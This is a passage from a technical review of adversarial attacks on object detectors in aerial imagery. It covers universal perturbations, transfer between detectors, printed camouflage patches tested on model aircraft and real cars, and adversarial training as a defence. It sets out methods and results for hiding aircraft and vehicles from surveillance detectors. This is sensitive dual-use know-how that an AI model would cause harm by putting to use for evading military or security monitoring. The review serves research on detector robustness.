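Peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR) is calculated from MSE, the mean squared change over all pixels. Moving every pixel by 20 levels gives a PSNR of 22 decibels. The camouflage perturbations built on Faster R-CNN with ResNet-50 score 42.5 decibels, which corresponds to a typical change of about 2 levels across the whole image. But they alter only 9% of the pixels, and those pixels typically change by about 6 levels. Averaging over the whole scene therefore makes a perturbation on a few small aircraft look fainter than it is.

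The transfer rate of DAG, the attack on region proposals, depends heavily on the settings. Li, Xu and colleagues built DAG perturbations on Faster R-CNN and held image quality roughly equal across attacks. These perturbations cut the mAP of four other detectors by 45 to 80%. Pham and colleagues report a success rate of only 16% for DAG in their transfer test, compared with 74 to 84% for their unlimited attack.

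## Can one perturbation work on many images and many detectors?

A single patch can work on many images and detectors to some extent. Each patch in the aircraft experiments had to hide many aircraft, and some patches also fooled other detectors. It is not yet known whether a faint whole-image perturbation can do the same, because nobody seems to have built one on an aerial detector and tested it on new scenes and on other aerial detectors. The closest evidence comes from scene classifiers, cameras on the ground and photographs of people.

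A perturbation that works on many images appeals to attackers because it is fast to apply. The attacker computes it once in advance, which takes a long time, and then only has to add it to each image. Dai and colleagues instead computed a new perturbation for each image.

### Universal over images, universal over models

Zhang, Benz and colleagues (2021), in *A Survey on Universal Adversarial Attack*, define the idea for classifiers. Let $k(x)$ be the label a model gives to image $x$, and let $\mu$ be the distribution that the images come from. A single perturbation $v$ is universal if it changes the label of most images while staying within the budget. With the required share written as $s$, the condition is

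$$\Pr_{x \sim \mu}\left[\,k(x+v) \neq k(x)\,\right] \geq s, \qquad \lVert v \rVert_{\infty} \leq \epsilon$$

The probability on the left is the fooling ratio, and $\lVert v \rVert_{\infty}$ is the largest change to any pixel value. A common choice for $\epsilon$ is 10/255.

The definition covers only one model, so a perturbation can meet it by fooling that model on most images. Some papers also use "universal" for attacks that fool many models, even if every image needs its own perturbation. Finding a single $v$ that works on most images and most models is much harder than achieving either one alone.

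A perturbation that works on many images against one model may not work against another. For example, a model that scores a four-pixel image by adding up the pixels has weights (1, 1, 1, 1). Its gradient is the same for every image, and darkening each pixel by $\epsilon$ lowers every score by $4\epsilon$. If a second model has weights (1, −1, 1, −1), the same darkening changes its score by $-\epsilon + \epsilon - \epsilon + \epsilon = 0$ for every image.

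Zhang and colleagues review two explanations for universal perturbations, which lead to different expectations about transfer. The geometric explanation is that shifting most images in one of a small set of directions moves them across the model's decision boundary. Another model has its own boundary and may not share those directions, so the perturbation may not transfer. The other explanation is that the perturbation contains features of its own, which are so strong that the network treats the underlying image as noise. For example, one perturbation designed to make classifiers label images "sea lion" looks somewhat like a sea lion. Networks trained on similar data could well share such features, in which case the perturbation should transfer.

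### Suppressing every box in a scene

To blind a detector, $v$ has to suppress the detection of every object in a scene. U-DOS (Universal Dense Object Suppression) was an early method for this. *Resilience of Autonomous Vehicle Object Category Detection to Universal Adversarial Perturbations* (Teli and Oh, 2021) describes a simplified version.

1. Start with $v = 0$ and take the first training image, $I_1$.
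2. For the current image $I_i$, start a correction $v_i$ at zero, run the detector on $I_i + v + v_i$ and add up the class confidence of all its detections:

$$\mathcal{F}(I_i, v, v_i) = \sum_{r \in \mathcal{R}} P_{\text{obj}}(r \mid I_i + v + v_i)$$

3. Adjust $v_i$ by gradient descent to lower $\mathcal{F} + \lVert v + v_i \rVert$. The second term is the average size of the change per pixel, which keeps the perturbation faint.
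4. Update $v$ with the correction, keep every pixel's change below a limit $\xi$, and move on to the next image. Go through the training set many times.

Here $\mathcal{R}$ is the set of detections on the perturbed image, and $P_{\text{obj}}$ is the confidence of the most likely object class for each detection. Because the objective is a sum, it includes weak detections as well as the strongest one. The original method also raised the probability of "background", but Teli and Oh dropped that term because some detectors have no background class.

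Teli and Oh attacked Faster R-CNN on street objects from COCO, using up to 500 images, 250 passes and a perturbation limit of 10. They made a separate perturbation for each of five classes. These hid cars, trucks, traffic lights and stop signs from the detector in most images, but people were harder to hide. In the ranking Teli and Oh consider more meaningful, the order of resistance nearly matches the order by number of training samples, which ranges from 64,115 for people to 1,734 for stop signs. Rare classes in an overhead dataset may likewise be easier to hide, though five classes are too few to establish the pattern. Teli and Oh tested the perturbations only on the detector used to optimise them, with images from that detector's training set.

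Their study uses two measures, both of which fall as the attack gets stronger. The image-level "blind degree" is the share of images in which the detector still finds at least one object. The instance-level version is the average number of objects it still finds per image. The image-level measure is a poor one for overhead scenes. Suppose $v$ hides each object with a probability of 95%, independently of the others. The detector then finds nothing in 70% of photographs with seven objects, the COCO average, but in only 3% of scenes with 67 objects, the DOTA average, although the attack hides the same share of objects in both.

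The perturbation also has to work at every position, because it is fixed to the image frame while an aircraft can appear anywhere in it. A repeating texture would do that. *Data-Free Universal Adversarial Perturbation and Black-Box Attack* (2021) reports that plain stripes or a checkerboard, made without optimisation, are a strong attack on classifiers and also affect object detectors. Because these patterns are made without a surrogate model, they cannot overfit to one.

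*Structured Universal Adversarial Attacks on Object Detection for Video Sequences* (Jacob, Shao and Kasneci, 2025) averaged the loss over all frames of a video and concentrated the perturbation in the background. This perturbation removed the boxes of Mask R-CNN, a two-stage detector that also outlines each object. But successive frames from a surveillance camera share most of their background, so they vary less than the images in a collection of satellite scenes.

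### Evidence from scene classification

The only clear test of a single $v$ across both images and models used overhead scene classifiers, which assign one label, such as "airport" or "forest", to a whole image. In *Universal adversarial perturbation for remote sensing images*, Wang, Yin and colleagues (2022) trained a network to generate the perturbation from 1,900 images in 38 classes, with a limit of 10 brightness levels. They then strengthened it in the regions that tend to influence classifiers most and weakened it elsewhere.

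The perturbations made the model they were built on misclassify 95 to 97% of 9,158 other images. They made the other three models misclassify 72 to 93%, with an average of 85%. The average was 91% when both models came from the same family (VGG or ResNet) and 82% when they came from different families. In this case, then, perturbations that worked on many images also worked well on other models. However, all four classifiers were CNNs trained on the same data.

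VGG19 assigned more than 88% of the perturbed images to three of the 38 classes, which fits the idea that the perturbation carries features of its own. Detectors show a similar pattern. In *Adversarial Tracking* (2026), universal perturbations with a budget of 8 produced dense false boxes in driving scenes, which YOLOv3 mostly labelled "bird" and YOLOv4 mostly labelled "chair". If each perturbation was built on the detector it attacked, the two detectors had different weaknesses, which would make transfer harder. The universal attacks were generally weaker than attacks computed for each image.

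### What UAE-RS can show about detectors

*Universal Adversarial Examples in Remote Sensing* (Xu and Ghamisi, 2022) uses "universal" to mean across models, not across images. Its Mixup-Attack computes a new perturbation for every image. The attack averages ten training images from different classes into a blend that belongs to none of those classes, then changes the target image so that its features in an early layer of the surrogate model resemble those of the blend. It uses an early layer because different networks have similar early features. A small additional term raises the ordinary classification loss, and momentum steadies the steps. A variant, Mixcut-Attack, stitches strips of the ten images together instead of averaging them.

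Much of the improvement in transfer comes from the early-layer term. With ResNet18 as surrogate and Inception-v3 as victim, the classification loss alone fooled the victim on 32% of images from the UCM land-use dataset. Adding the early-layer term raised this to 65%, and adding momentum raised it to 71%. However, success on the surrogate itself fell from 100% for the plain iterated attack to 83%.

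The UAE-RS dataset contains attack images made with these methods. It has 6,050 scenes for classification, made using ResNet18, and ten large images for segmentation, made using FCN-8s. On the larger classification set, the accuracy of 15 other classifiers fell from 88–96% to 6–23%. The attacks sometimes had less effect on segmentation networks. On the five images of Zurich, the mean F1 score, which combines precision and recall, fell from 66–83% on clean images to 32–67% for 13 other networks.

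These results are relevant to detection because a detector may keep the early features of the classifier backbone it started from. But UAE-RS cannot measure an attack on detection, because its classification scenes have no boxes, so AP cannot be calculated, and an attack succeeds by changing one label. It also does not test whether one perturbation works on many images, since the perturbation for one airport image need not work on another.

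### One detector design, three cameras

Van Lier, den Hollander and Kuijf (2024), at the Dutch research organisation TNO, ran the most informative test on detectors. In *Adversarial AI image perturbation attack invariant to object scale and type*, they attacked YOLOv3 on footage of military and civilian vehicles filmed from 1,000 to 4,500 metres away. They call the perturbation a patch, but it covers the whole image and has a budget of 8/255.

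A perturbation trained only on vehicles at 1,500 metres lowered the average mAP at the other distances from 0.55 to 0.07. Uniform noise with the same limit left mAP at 0.55, and shuffling the perturbation's pixels lowered it only to 0.46, so the effect came from how the pixels were arranged. The abstract reports a median reduction above 95% in this test, but the median of the detailed results is 90%.

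The researchers trained a separate YOLOv3 for daytime infrared, night-time infrared and visible light. They then built a perturbation on each detector, using only two of the nine vehicle types. The table shows the average reduction in mAP. Where a perturbation was tested on the same camera and time of day it was built for, the figure is for the seven vehicle types left out of its training.

| Perturbation built for | Infrared, day | Infrared, night | Visible light, day |
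|---|---|---|---|
| Infrared, day | 97% | 39% | 29% |
| Infrared, night | 42% | 87% | 18% |
| Visible light, day | 7% | 2% | 75% |

Each perturbation was universal across vehicle types but lost more than half of its effect when the images and the detector changed, even though the three detectors had the same architecture, starting weights from COCO and training settings. Because the images and the detector changed together, the experiment can't show which was responsible for the loss. Van Lier and colleagues would have had to run two of the detectors on the same footage to separate the two effects.

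### Patches and object size

A patch trained on many images is already universal over images, because the training minimises an average:

$$p^{*} = \arg\min_{p} \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbb{E}_{t}\left[L\left(A(x_i, p, t)\right)\right]$$

Here $A$ pastes the pattern $p$ onto the objects in image $x_i$ after a random change $t$ of size, angle or lighting, and $L$ measures how confidently the surrogate still detects them. No single image can determine the pattern. A patch also moves with the object, so unlike a whole-image perturbation, it doesn't have to work at every position in the frame. Lian and colleagues therefore tested universality across both images and detectors when they tried such patches on other detectors.

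Variation in object size is harder for one patch to handle. A 2022 drone study, *Adversarial Patch Attack on Multi-Scale Object Detection for UAV Remote Sensing Images*, used pictures taken from heights of 25 to 120 metres. During training, the method rescales the patch according to the height recorded for each picture and optimises it jointly for objects of all sizes. The table gives success rates at a confidence threshold of 0.5, apparently for YOLOv3. The rate seems to measure missed objects, since it is about 1% for unpatched pictures.

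| Patch | 25–40 m | 45–60 m | 65–80 m | 85–100 m | 105–120 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random pattern | 1% | 1% | 3% | 2% | 2% |
| DPatch (an earlier method) | 2% | 1% | 21% | 78% | 78% |
| "OBJ" baseline | 97% | 93% | 88% | 80% | 64% |
| Multi-scale patch | 96% | 94% | 95% | 91% | 87% |

DPatch works only from high up and the "OBJ" baseline works best from low down, so their ranking depends on the height tested. The multi-scale patch does well at all heights. Its results were less even on the other detector, apparently YOLOv5, with 49% at the lowest heights and 82% at the greatest. The tables show that one patch can work across sizes, but not whether it can work across models, because they include no test of a patch built on one of these detectors and tried on the other.

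### Which surrogates give the most transferable patches?

The widest test of patches across models uses photographs of people. *Network transferability of adversarial patches in real-time object detection* (Bayer, Becker and colleagues, 2024) built ten patches on each of 28 fast detectors and tested all 280 on every detector. The detectors came from the YOLOv7 to YOLOv10, YOLO-NAS and RT-DETR families; RT-DETR is a fast relative of DETR. Each patch's width was three-quarters of the shorter side of the person's bounding box.

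Larger models usually gave more transferable patches than smaller models of the same type. The large YOLOv9 and YOLOv10 models were the best surrogates, while YOLO-NAS, RT-DETR and the two smallest YOLOv8 models were the worst. These results are more convincing evidence that large models have an advantage than the photograph tests by Pham and colleagues, because all patches here covered the same area, whereas larger surrogates in those tests also produced much stronger noise. The advantage also fits one result in the aircraft matrix, where the patch from YOLOv5n, the smallest YOLOv5, transferred worst.

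The poor results with RT-DETR and YOLO-NAS as surrogates are harder to interpret. Patches trained on most other detectors harmed these two more than their own patches did. If optimisation fails on the surrogate itself, the resulting patch is weak and gives little evidence about whether a strong one would transfer. The loss function may be part of the reason, since it lowers only the highest score in the image. In the pedestrian tests, patches trained on D-DETR, another transformer-based detector, transferred well to YOLO models, so a transformer architecture alone does not make a detector a bad surrogate.

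Bayer and colleagues also pasted plain grey squares onto people in images and found that all the networks seemed sensitive to mid-grey in particular. They suspect this is because training often fills empty parts of an image with that shade. If they are right, detectors trained the same way can share a weakness that a noise control would not reveal, so tests on aerial detectors should also include a grey patch.

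### The missing experiment

Literature searches that included 2025 and 2026 found no universal whole-image perturbation tested across several aerial detectors. *Towards Cross-task Universal Perturbation against Black-box Object Detectors in Autonomous Driving* studies such perturbations for street scenes. Its results may not carry over because, according to *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, aerial detectors are becoming more specialised for dense layouts, varying scale and arbitrary orientation.

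Most of what the experiment would need is already public. Researchers could train four detectors on DOTA, for example Oriented R-CNN, Rotated RetinaNet, an anchor-free YOLO and a DETR-type model. They would then build one perturbation on each detector with a budget of 8/255, cutting the training scenes at random positions so that the perturbation could not depend on where the tiles begin. Finally, they would add each perturbation, unchanged, to new scenes and run all four detectors on them.

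Two comparisons would make the scores interpretable. The first is with an attack computed separately for each image, using the same surrogate and budget, which would show how much effect the attacker loses by using one pattern for every image. The second is with uniform noise, a shuffled copy of the perturbation and plain stripes, which would show how much of the damage depends on the surrogate. The researchers should also repeat each run, because Wang and colleagues obtained visibly different perturbations from the same network just by shuffling the training images.

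A second round could optimise one perturbation on three of the detectors together and test it on the fourth. At least one detector used for testing should have different starting weights and training images from the other three, since an attacker can't count on having the same ones as the operator.

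## Does transfer survive printing, distance and weather?

Transfer can survive printing, but this depends heavily on the attack and on where the pattern is placed. In a 2023 test with twenty detectors, printed patterns under model aircraft hid most of the aircraft from detectors that the attacker had not used, while patterns beside the aircraft hid almost none. The evidence on distance and weather is thinner and comes from attacks on a single known detector.

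A printed pattern has to transfer from the surrogate detector to a different one, and from the image files in which the attacker computed it to photographs of real scenes. The patch experiments in the earlier sections pasted patterns into image files, so they measured only transfer between detectors.

### What printing and photography take away

Printers cannot reproduce every colour a file can contain, so printing changes the pattern. The camera's lens, sensor and processing alter it again, and sharp differences between neighbouring pixels are especially hard to capture. *Physical Adversarial Attacks on an Aerial Imagery Object Detector* (Du, Chen and colleagues, 2022) describes an early experiment in which other researchers printed perturbed images, photographed them with a phone and found that the attack had weakened.

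Near-invisible perturbations do worst in the physical world. Mei and colleagues explain that they lose their effect there because they cover the whole image and are too faint for a camera to record. An attacker needs access to the operator's image files to use one, so transfer rates for whole-image perturbations are weak evidence of what a printed pattern could do.

Distance reduces the number of pixels that record the pattern. In a satellite image whose pixels each cover 30 centimetres of ground, a pattern one metre wide is about three pixels across, and most of its detail averages out. A slanted view squeezes the pattern in one direction. Haze lowers its contrast by mixing pale grey into its colours, and shadows can darken part of it.

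Researchers who test a printed patch only on an unseen detector cannot tell whether printing or the change of detector weakened the attack. Suppose a patch in image files removes 80% of the detections made by the surrogate, the detector it was built on. If changing the detector halves this effect, and printing and photography remove a quarter of what remains, the patch removes 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.75 = 30% of the unseen detector's detections. This calculation assumes that the losses are independent, which may be wrong. Fine detail may be the part of a pattern most specific to the surrogate, and cameras also lose fine detail first, so printing might mainly remove what would not have transferred anyway. To separate the two losses, researchers also have to test the printed patch on the surrogate.

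### Eighteen model aircraft and twenty detectors

*CBA* (Lian, Wang and colleagues, 2023) reports both measurements. The team photographed 18 model aircraft, each at 1:400 scale, and ran twenty DOTA-trained detectors on the photographs. For each detector, they recorded the mean confidence over the 18 aircraft. They treated any aircraft with a confidence below 0.2 as undetected and counted its confidence as zero in the mean.

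They compared their new attack, the Contextual Background Attack (CBA), with the group's 2022 patches, which Lian and colleagues had named AP-PA. AP-PA patches lie on or beside the aircraft, while a CBA pattern lies on the ground under and around it and leaves the aircraft unaltered. During optimisation, the researchers changed only the pixels around an image of an aircraft in the middle of the pattern.

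The table gives mean confidence for eight of the detectors. In each pair, the first number is for a patch built on the detector itself and the second is for a patch built on YOLOv5n. The last row averages the 15 detectors for which the paper lists both numbers. Lower confidence means a stronger attack.

| Detector | No patch | AP-PA beside aircraft | AP-PA on aircraft | CBA under and around aircraft |
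|---|---|---|---|---|
| SSD | 0.996 | 0.929 / 0.917 | 0.246 / 0.754 | 0.000 / 0.082 |
| Faster R-CNN | 0.996 | 0.968 / 0.993 | 0.503 / 0.609 | 0.264 / 0.128 |
| Swin detector | 0.998 | 0.889 / 0.975 | 0.867 / 0.993 | 0.022 / 0.029 |
| YOLOv2 | 0.862 | 0.771 / 0.868 | 0.038 / 0.096 | 0.000 / 0.000 |
| YOLOv3 | 0.897 | 0.774 / 0.869 | 0.851 / 0.813 | 0.014 / 0.202 |
| RetinaNet | 0.988 | 0.899 / 0.963 | 0.603 / 0.804 | 0.000 / 0.000 |
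| Mask R-CNN | 0.933 | 0.743 / 0.855 | 0.839 / 0.603 | 0.126 / 0.208 |
| VarifocalNet | 0.921 | 0.847 / 0.882 | 0.701 / 0.689 | 0.438 / 0.000 |
| Mean of 15 detectors | 0.917 | 0.812 / 0.875 | 0.586 / 0.634 | 0.063 / 0.061 |

The AP-PA patches beside the aircraft failed mainly because they lost almost all their effect when printed and photographed. The same kind of patch had worked in image files, but in the photographs every detector kept more than three-quarters of its normal confidence, even when the patch had been made using that detector. Switching to a different detector reduced the effect only a little further.

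When printed AP-PA patches were placed on the aircraft, the patch trained on SSD lowered SSD's confidence to 0.246, while the patch trained on YOLOv5n left it at 0.754. The attack on SSD therefore lost most of its effect because of the change of detector. Swin's confidence stayed at 0.867 even under the patch trained on Swin, so its score of 0.993 under the YOLOv5n patch reflects a weak printed attack more than a failure to transfer.

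CBA patterns built on YOLOv5n survived both changes. The paper lists results for each aircraft on 16 unseen detectors, 288 combinations in all. The detectors found the aircraft in 40 of these with the CBA pattern, 240 with AP-PA patches on the aircraft, and 286 with AP-PA patches beside it. Seven detectors found no aircraft over the CBA pattern.

Mean confidence on the 16 detectors ranged from 0.000 to 0.208, but a mean near 0.2 can include some confident detections. YOLOv5l, with a mean of 0.198, missed 13 of the 18 aircraft but found the other five, three of them with a confidence above 0.8. An operator using YOLOv5l could still tell that an airfield was occupied but would not get an accurate count.

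### How far the CBA result depends on its set-up

CBA's advantage over AP-PA was much larger in print than in tests on image files. In the file tests, with YOLOv5n as surrogate, nine other detectors averaged 58% AP against the CBA patterns and 61% against the AP-PA patches beside the aircraft. However, the CBA pattern also lay beside the aircraft in the file tests, whereas on the table it lay underneath and around them. Printing may therefore have weakened the CBA pattern considerably, while its better position made up for the loss.

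To check whether size and position alone explained the result, the researchers printed AP-PA patterns in the same size and position as CBA, and report that these barely affected the predictions. This is useful evidence that the CBA pattern itself matters, since any colourful sheet under an aircraft might confuse a detector trained on concrete and grass. But the evidence is limited to example pictures, and the printed test had no random-noise control. Running twenty detectors on the same scene with a sheet of random colours under each aircraft would have settled the point.

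The choice of surrogate also makes the headline range look better than it should. In *CBA*'s full matrix, patterns built on Faster R-CNN left the 19 other detectors with an average confidence of 0.24. YOLOv5x's confidence, however, fell only from 0.909 without a patch to 0.736 under the Faster R-CNN pattern and 0.716 under the Swin pattern. An attacker who picked either surrogate would have failed to hide most aircraft from YOLOv5x.

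The YOLOv2 pattern transferred poorly, which fits the group's view that weak detectors make poor surrogates. SSD, another old detector that patches fool easily, does not fit this view well, because its CBA pattern left the other 19 detectors with an average confidence of 0.09, one of the best results in the matrix. As in the image-file tests, a victim's own pattern was not always the most effective. VarifocalNet's confidence was 0.438 under its own pattern, but it detected nothing under the YOLOv5n pattern.

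The ranking of victim detectors changed too. The Swin detector again resisted patches on the aircraft best, but it found only two of the 18 aircraft over the CBA pattern. A detector's resistance to one placement therefore does not reliably predict its resistance to another.

### What a tabletop scene can establish

A tabletop test uses a real printer, camera and light, so it shows that the attack also works outside image files. The researchers also varied the brightness in six steps and the viewing angle in four, and report that the detector's confidence stayed below 0.2 for every protected aircraft.

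A 1:400 tabletop model leaves out most of the effects of distance. A camera one metre above the table corresponds to a height of 400 metres, but the light crosses only one metre of air, so haze has no effect. The camera also records too much detail. A satellite pixel that covers half a metre of ground would cover 1.25 millimetres of the table, and an ordinary camera at close range resolves much smaller features. Unless researchers reduce the photographs to the resolution of real overhead images, the detector receives a sharper pattern than it would from a satellite.

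Eighteen aircraft in one scene also provide fewer than 18 independent tests. Four of the aircraft account for 25 of the 40 detections that remained over the YOLOv5n pattern, and two of those four were each found by seven of the 16 detectors. Their shape, position or lighting probably made them easier to find. A different set of aircraft could have given the attacker noticeably better or worse results.

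The earlier physical tests by Lian and colleagues show that selected examples can mislead. In 2022 they photographed AP-PA patches and pasted the photographs onto aircraft in a public aerial image. Some detection scores fell from 1 to 0. This procedure includes the effects of camera and colour but not those of viewing distance in the final scene. They also photographed model aircraft from several angles and distances, and reported strong effects on most of them. In the 2023 experiment, which covered many detectors, AP-PA often failed even on the detector it was built on.

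Both experiments come from one laboratory, at Northwestern Polytechnical University in Xi'an, which also trained the victim detectors. The laboratory reported weak scores for AP-PA, its own method, which is some reason to trust the numbers. But shared training data, software and photographic set-up could make these detectors easier to fool with the same pattern than detectors from separate operators would be. The CBA result is good evidence that a printed pattern can transfer between detector designs, but it does not show how often one would transfer to an operator's system.

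### Real cars from 40 and 60 metres

Du and colleagues tested full-size patches on real cars, but only against the detector they had used to optimise the patches, a YOLOv3 trained on overhead pictures of cars. They filmed a side street from the tenth floor of a building, about 40 metres up, and a car park from a drone at 60 metres. Some patches lay on the car's roof, while others formed strips on the ground around three sides of the car.

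They measured the fall in the objectness score $s$. In image files, where the same car appears with and without a patch, they used the average objectness reduction rate (AORR):

$$\mathrm{AORR} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n}\frac{s_k - \tilde{s}_k}{s_k}$$

Here $s_k$ is the score of car $k$ without the patch and $\tilde{s}_k$ is its score with the patch. Outdoors, no two video frames match exactly, so the researchers divided a car's average score in frames with the patch by its average score in frames without it. They call this the objectness score ratio (OSR). An OSR of 0.25 means the car's average score with the patch was a quarter of its average score without it.

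The table compares the outdoor results for stationary cars in sunlight with the file tests. For the file tests it shows 1 − AORR, which is close enough to the outdoor ratio for a rough comparison.

| Share of objectness score kept | Street, roof patch | Street, patch around car | Car park, roof patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grey car, outdoors | 0.25 | 0.43 | 0.51 |
| White car, outdoors | 0.29 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
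| Adversarial patch in image files | 0.29 | 0.19 | 0.12 |
| Random pattern in image files | 0.71 | 0.78 | 0.49 |

In the street tests, roof patches worked almost as well outdoors as in image files. They also worked in shade and on moving cars, where the ratio was between 0.20 and 0.34. Strips around the car worked better than roof patches in image files but worse outdoors, although the outdoor tests of strips covered only two cars in one lighting condition.

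In the car park, roof patches lost much of their effect on the same two cars. The greater height may be the reason, but the camera, scene and patch had also changed, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of distance. A third car, blue and in the shade, kept only 0.21 of its score there, so results varied as much between cars as between the two heights.

The missing outdoor control matters most for the white car. A random pattern added digitally to images left cars in the car park with about half of their score, while the adversarial patch outdoors left the white car with three-quarters of its score. Covering part of the roof could therefore explain the white car's entire reduction. It is unlikely to explain the results on the street, where the roof patches did far better than random patterns.

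Du and colleagues conclude that printed patches pose a "palpable threat" to systems that process satellite imagery. Their outdoor results support this for low-flying drones and cameras on buildings. A satellite would record a patch the size of a car roof in only a few pixels, and they did not test patches at that resolution. They also optimised each patch on overhead images of the place where they later used it, which an attacker may not be able to do.

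### Simulated weather and a 2026 rerun

In June 2026, Jung Heum Woo and Eun-Kyu Lee revisited the same attack in *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*. They trained a YOLOv3 on the same kind of data, computed new patches and tested them digitally on images of the side street. Their outdoor results come from the earlier experiment by Du and colleagues. The table cites that work, all eleven values are identical, and the numbers of video frames add up to the same totals. The finding that roof patches work best outdoors is therefore still based on the original three cars.

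The new file tests measure mAP as well as objectness, and the two metrics rank the placements differently, so the comparison is less clear than the paper suggests. Patches around the car lowered objectness by 85.51%, compared with 72.59% for roof patches. But roof patches lowered mAP slightly further, from 56.2% to 6.0%, compared with 7.5% for patches around the car. Much of the roof patches' effect on mAP came from covering the car, since a random pattern on the roof lowered mAP to 20.0%, while one around the car left it at 27.3%. Relative to these random patterns, the patches around the car lowered mAP by 19.8 points and the roof patches by 14.0.

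Woo and Lee suggest that patches around a car depend on its surroundings and on exact placement, so small errors in position or viewpoint weaken them outdoors. A roof patch moves with the car, so it stays aligned. This explanation is plausible for narrow strips around a car, but it does not apply to every patch placed around a target. In the tabletop experiment, the pattern that filled the ground under and around an aircraft was much more effective than a patch on the aircraft.

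Both teams also simulated weather while optimising patches, to try to make them more robust. They brightened or darkened the whole image, or added rain, fog, snow or autumn colours. Du and colleagues found that patches optimised with simulated weather lowered objectness less than patches optimised without it, even when the test images contained simulated weather.

Woo and Lee found the same for objectness in all six of their comparisons and conclude that simulated weather doesn't help the attacker. But in the same six comparisons, patches optimised with simulated weather always lowered mAP further, for example to 4.9% instead of 7.5% for patches around the car. These patches may cause more false alarms or misplaced boxes, which lower mAP without lowering the cars' objectness scores. The mAP differences are small compared with the total drop, and the study gives only one result per setting,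 so it doesn't clearly show whether simulated weather helps or hurts the attack.

Weather alone also harms the detector. In Woo and Lee's tests, simulated weather lowered mAP on unpatched images from 56.2% to 34.2%. Measuring a patch's effect in bad weather therefore requires comparing scores on patched and unpatched images in that weather. The simulation is crude. It leaves out moving shadows, as Woo and Lee acknowledge, and rain and fog drawn onto images cannot replace measurements through a real atmosphere.

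A failed printed attack is weak evidence of safety, because the attacker may have optimised the pattern badly. When Woo and Lee varied only the weight of the term that keeps the pattern smooth, the reduction in objectness in image files ranged from 33% to 81%.

None of this shows whether patches transfer between detectors. Woo and Lee built and tested every patch on a single YOLOv3 model, as Du and colleagues had done, and they name this as a limitation. Results from one YOLO version may not hold even for the next. Du and colleagues cite earlier work in which patches that hid people from YOLOv2 transferred poorly to YOLOv3. If the code and data they released include the outdoor video, other researchers could run more detectors on the 5,783 frames with patches and measure transfer on real cars without printing new patches.

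## Does adversarial training of one detector block attacks built on others?

Adversarial training can block most of the effect of an attack built on another detector if the defender was trained on the same attack method. *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness and Adversarial Training Strategies for Object Detection* (Winter, Martini and colleagues, 2026) measured this on everyday photographs. A Faster R-CNN without adversarial training lost 91% of its mAP to perturbations built on YOLOv3, while one trained on the same attack method lost only 13%. Versions trained on other attack methods lost 50% to 86%. There is much less evidence for overhead images, and none of it measures transfer from a named surrogate detector.

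### Training against the worst case

Ordinary training adjusts a network's weights $\theta$ to lower its loss on clean images. Adversarial training lowers the loss on the worst attacked version of each image:

$$\min_{\theta} \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\lVert \delta \rVert_{\infty} \leq \epsilon} L(\theta;\, x+\delta,\, y)\right]$$

The inner maximisation is the attacker's problem of finding the perturbation $\delta$ within the budget that raises the loss most, and the outer minimisation is the defender's problem of training weights that lower this loss. Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a deep network, so trainers approximate it with a few steps of PGD. They recompute the perturbations throughout training because those that worked against earlier weights may not work after an update.

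Full ten-step PGD training is slow, so Li, Chen and Hu (2023), in *On the Importance of Backbone to the Adversarial Robustness of Object Detectors*, used a shortcut that processes each batch of images four times. Each backward pass gives gradients for both the pixels and the weights, so a single pass can improve both the attack and the defence. Their Faster R-CNN scored 32.2% mAP under attack, about the same as the 32.4% they got from full PGD training.

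For a detector, the loss has several parts:

$$L_{\text{det}} = L_{\text{cls}} + L_{\text{box}} + L_{\text{obj}}$$

The class loss $L_{\text{cls}}$ is usually the negative logarithm of the probability the detector gives the correct class. If an attack lowers that probability from 0.9 to 0.1, the loss rises from 0.11 to 2.30. The box loss $L_{\text{box}}$ compares the four predicted box numbers with the true ones, often using smooth L1. For an error $z$, smooth L1 equals $0.5z^2$ when $|z| < 1$ and $|z| - 0.5$ otherwise, so that one badly misplaced box doesn't dominate the sum. The objectness loss $L_{\text{obj}}$ covers every candidate box, including empty ones, so both hidden and invented objects raise it. Detectors without a separate objectness score treat "background" as one more class, so their loss has only the class and box terms.

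### Which errors to train on

The class and box losses can conflict. If brightening a pixel raises the class loss at a rate of 3 and lowers the box loss at a rate of 2, the total loss rises at a rate of 1. A sign-based attack therefore brightens the pixel, and the network trains on an image with a lower box loss than the original.

*Towards Adversarially Robust Object Detection* (2019) avoids this by building one perturbation to maximise class errors and another to maximise box errors, then training on whichever does more damage. *Robust and Accurate Object Detection via Adversarial Learning* (2021) adopts a similar rule, having found that attacking the total loss worked no better, and sometimes worse, than attacking the class loss alone.

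In an aerial image with 60 cars and two aircraft, most of an unweighted sum of the losses on each object comes from cars, so aircraft have little influence on either the attack or the training. *Class-Aware Robust Adversarial Training for Object Detection* (Chen, Kung and Chen, 2021) balances the loss over classes. In this image, for example, weights of 1/60 for each car and 1/2 for each aircraft would give the two classes equal influence.

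These refinements seem to matter less than the backbone the detector starts from. Li, Chen and Hu compared several versions of Faster R-CNN on VOC, a dataset of everyday photographs with 20 object classes. They used white-box attacks with 20 steps and a perturbation budget of 8/255. The table gives mAP in percent at an IoU threshold of 0.5.

| Training | Clean | Attack on class loss | Attack on box loss |
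|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 80.4 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Adversarial, total loss | 58.5 | 19.0 | 40.3 |
| Adversarial, more damaging of class and box attacks | 60.0 | 18.2 | 39.7 |
| Adversarial, class-aware | 58.2 | 19.1 | 39.8 |
| Adversarial, total loss, robust backbone | 69.7 | 32.2 | 51.8 |
| Adversarial, class-aware, robust backbone | 69.0 | 32.2 | 51.7 |

The robust backbone came from a classifier trained on attacked ImageNet images. It raised mAP under the class attack by 13 points, while the choice of loss changed mAP by about one point. The gain also depends on preserving what the backbone has learned. When Li, Chen and Hu updated the backbone's weights at the full learning rate with the same optimiser, the score under the class attack was only 21.2%.

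Even the best detector in the table lost more than half of its mAP under the class attack. It did much better under the box attack, so testing only box errors would make the defence look stronger than it is.

### Resisting one kind of attack without the other

In theory, a white-box test should settle the question of transfer. Let $L_V$ be the victim's loss and $\delta_S$ a perturbation built on a surrogate. If $\delta_S$ stays within the budget, then

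$$\max_{\lVert \delta \rVert_{\infty} \leq \epsilon} L_V(x+\delta) \;\geq\; L_V(x+\delta_S)$$

because the white-box attacker is free to choose $\delta_S$ too. A victim that withstands the true worst case withstands everything transferred to it within that budget.

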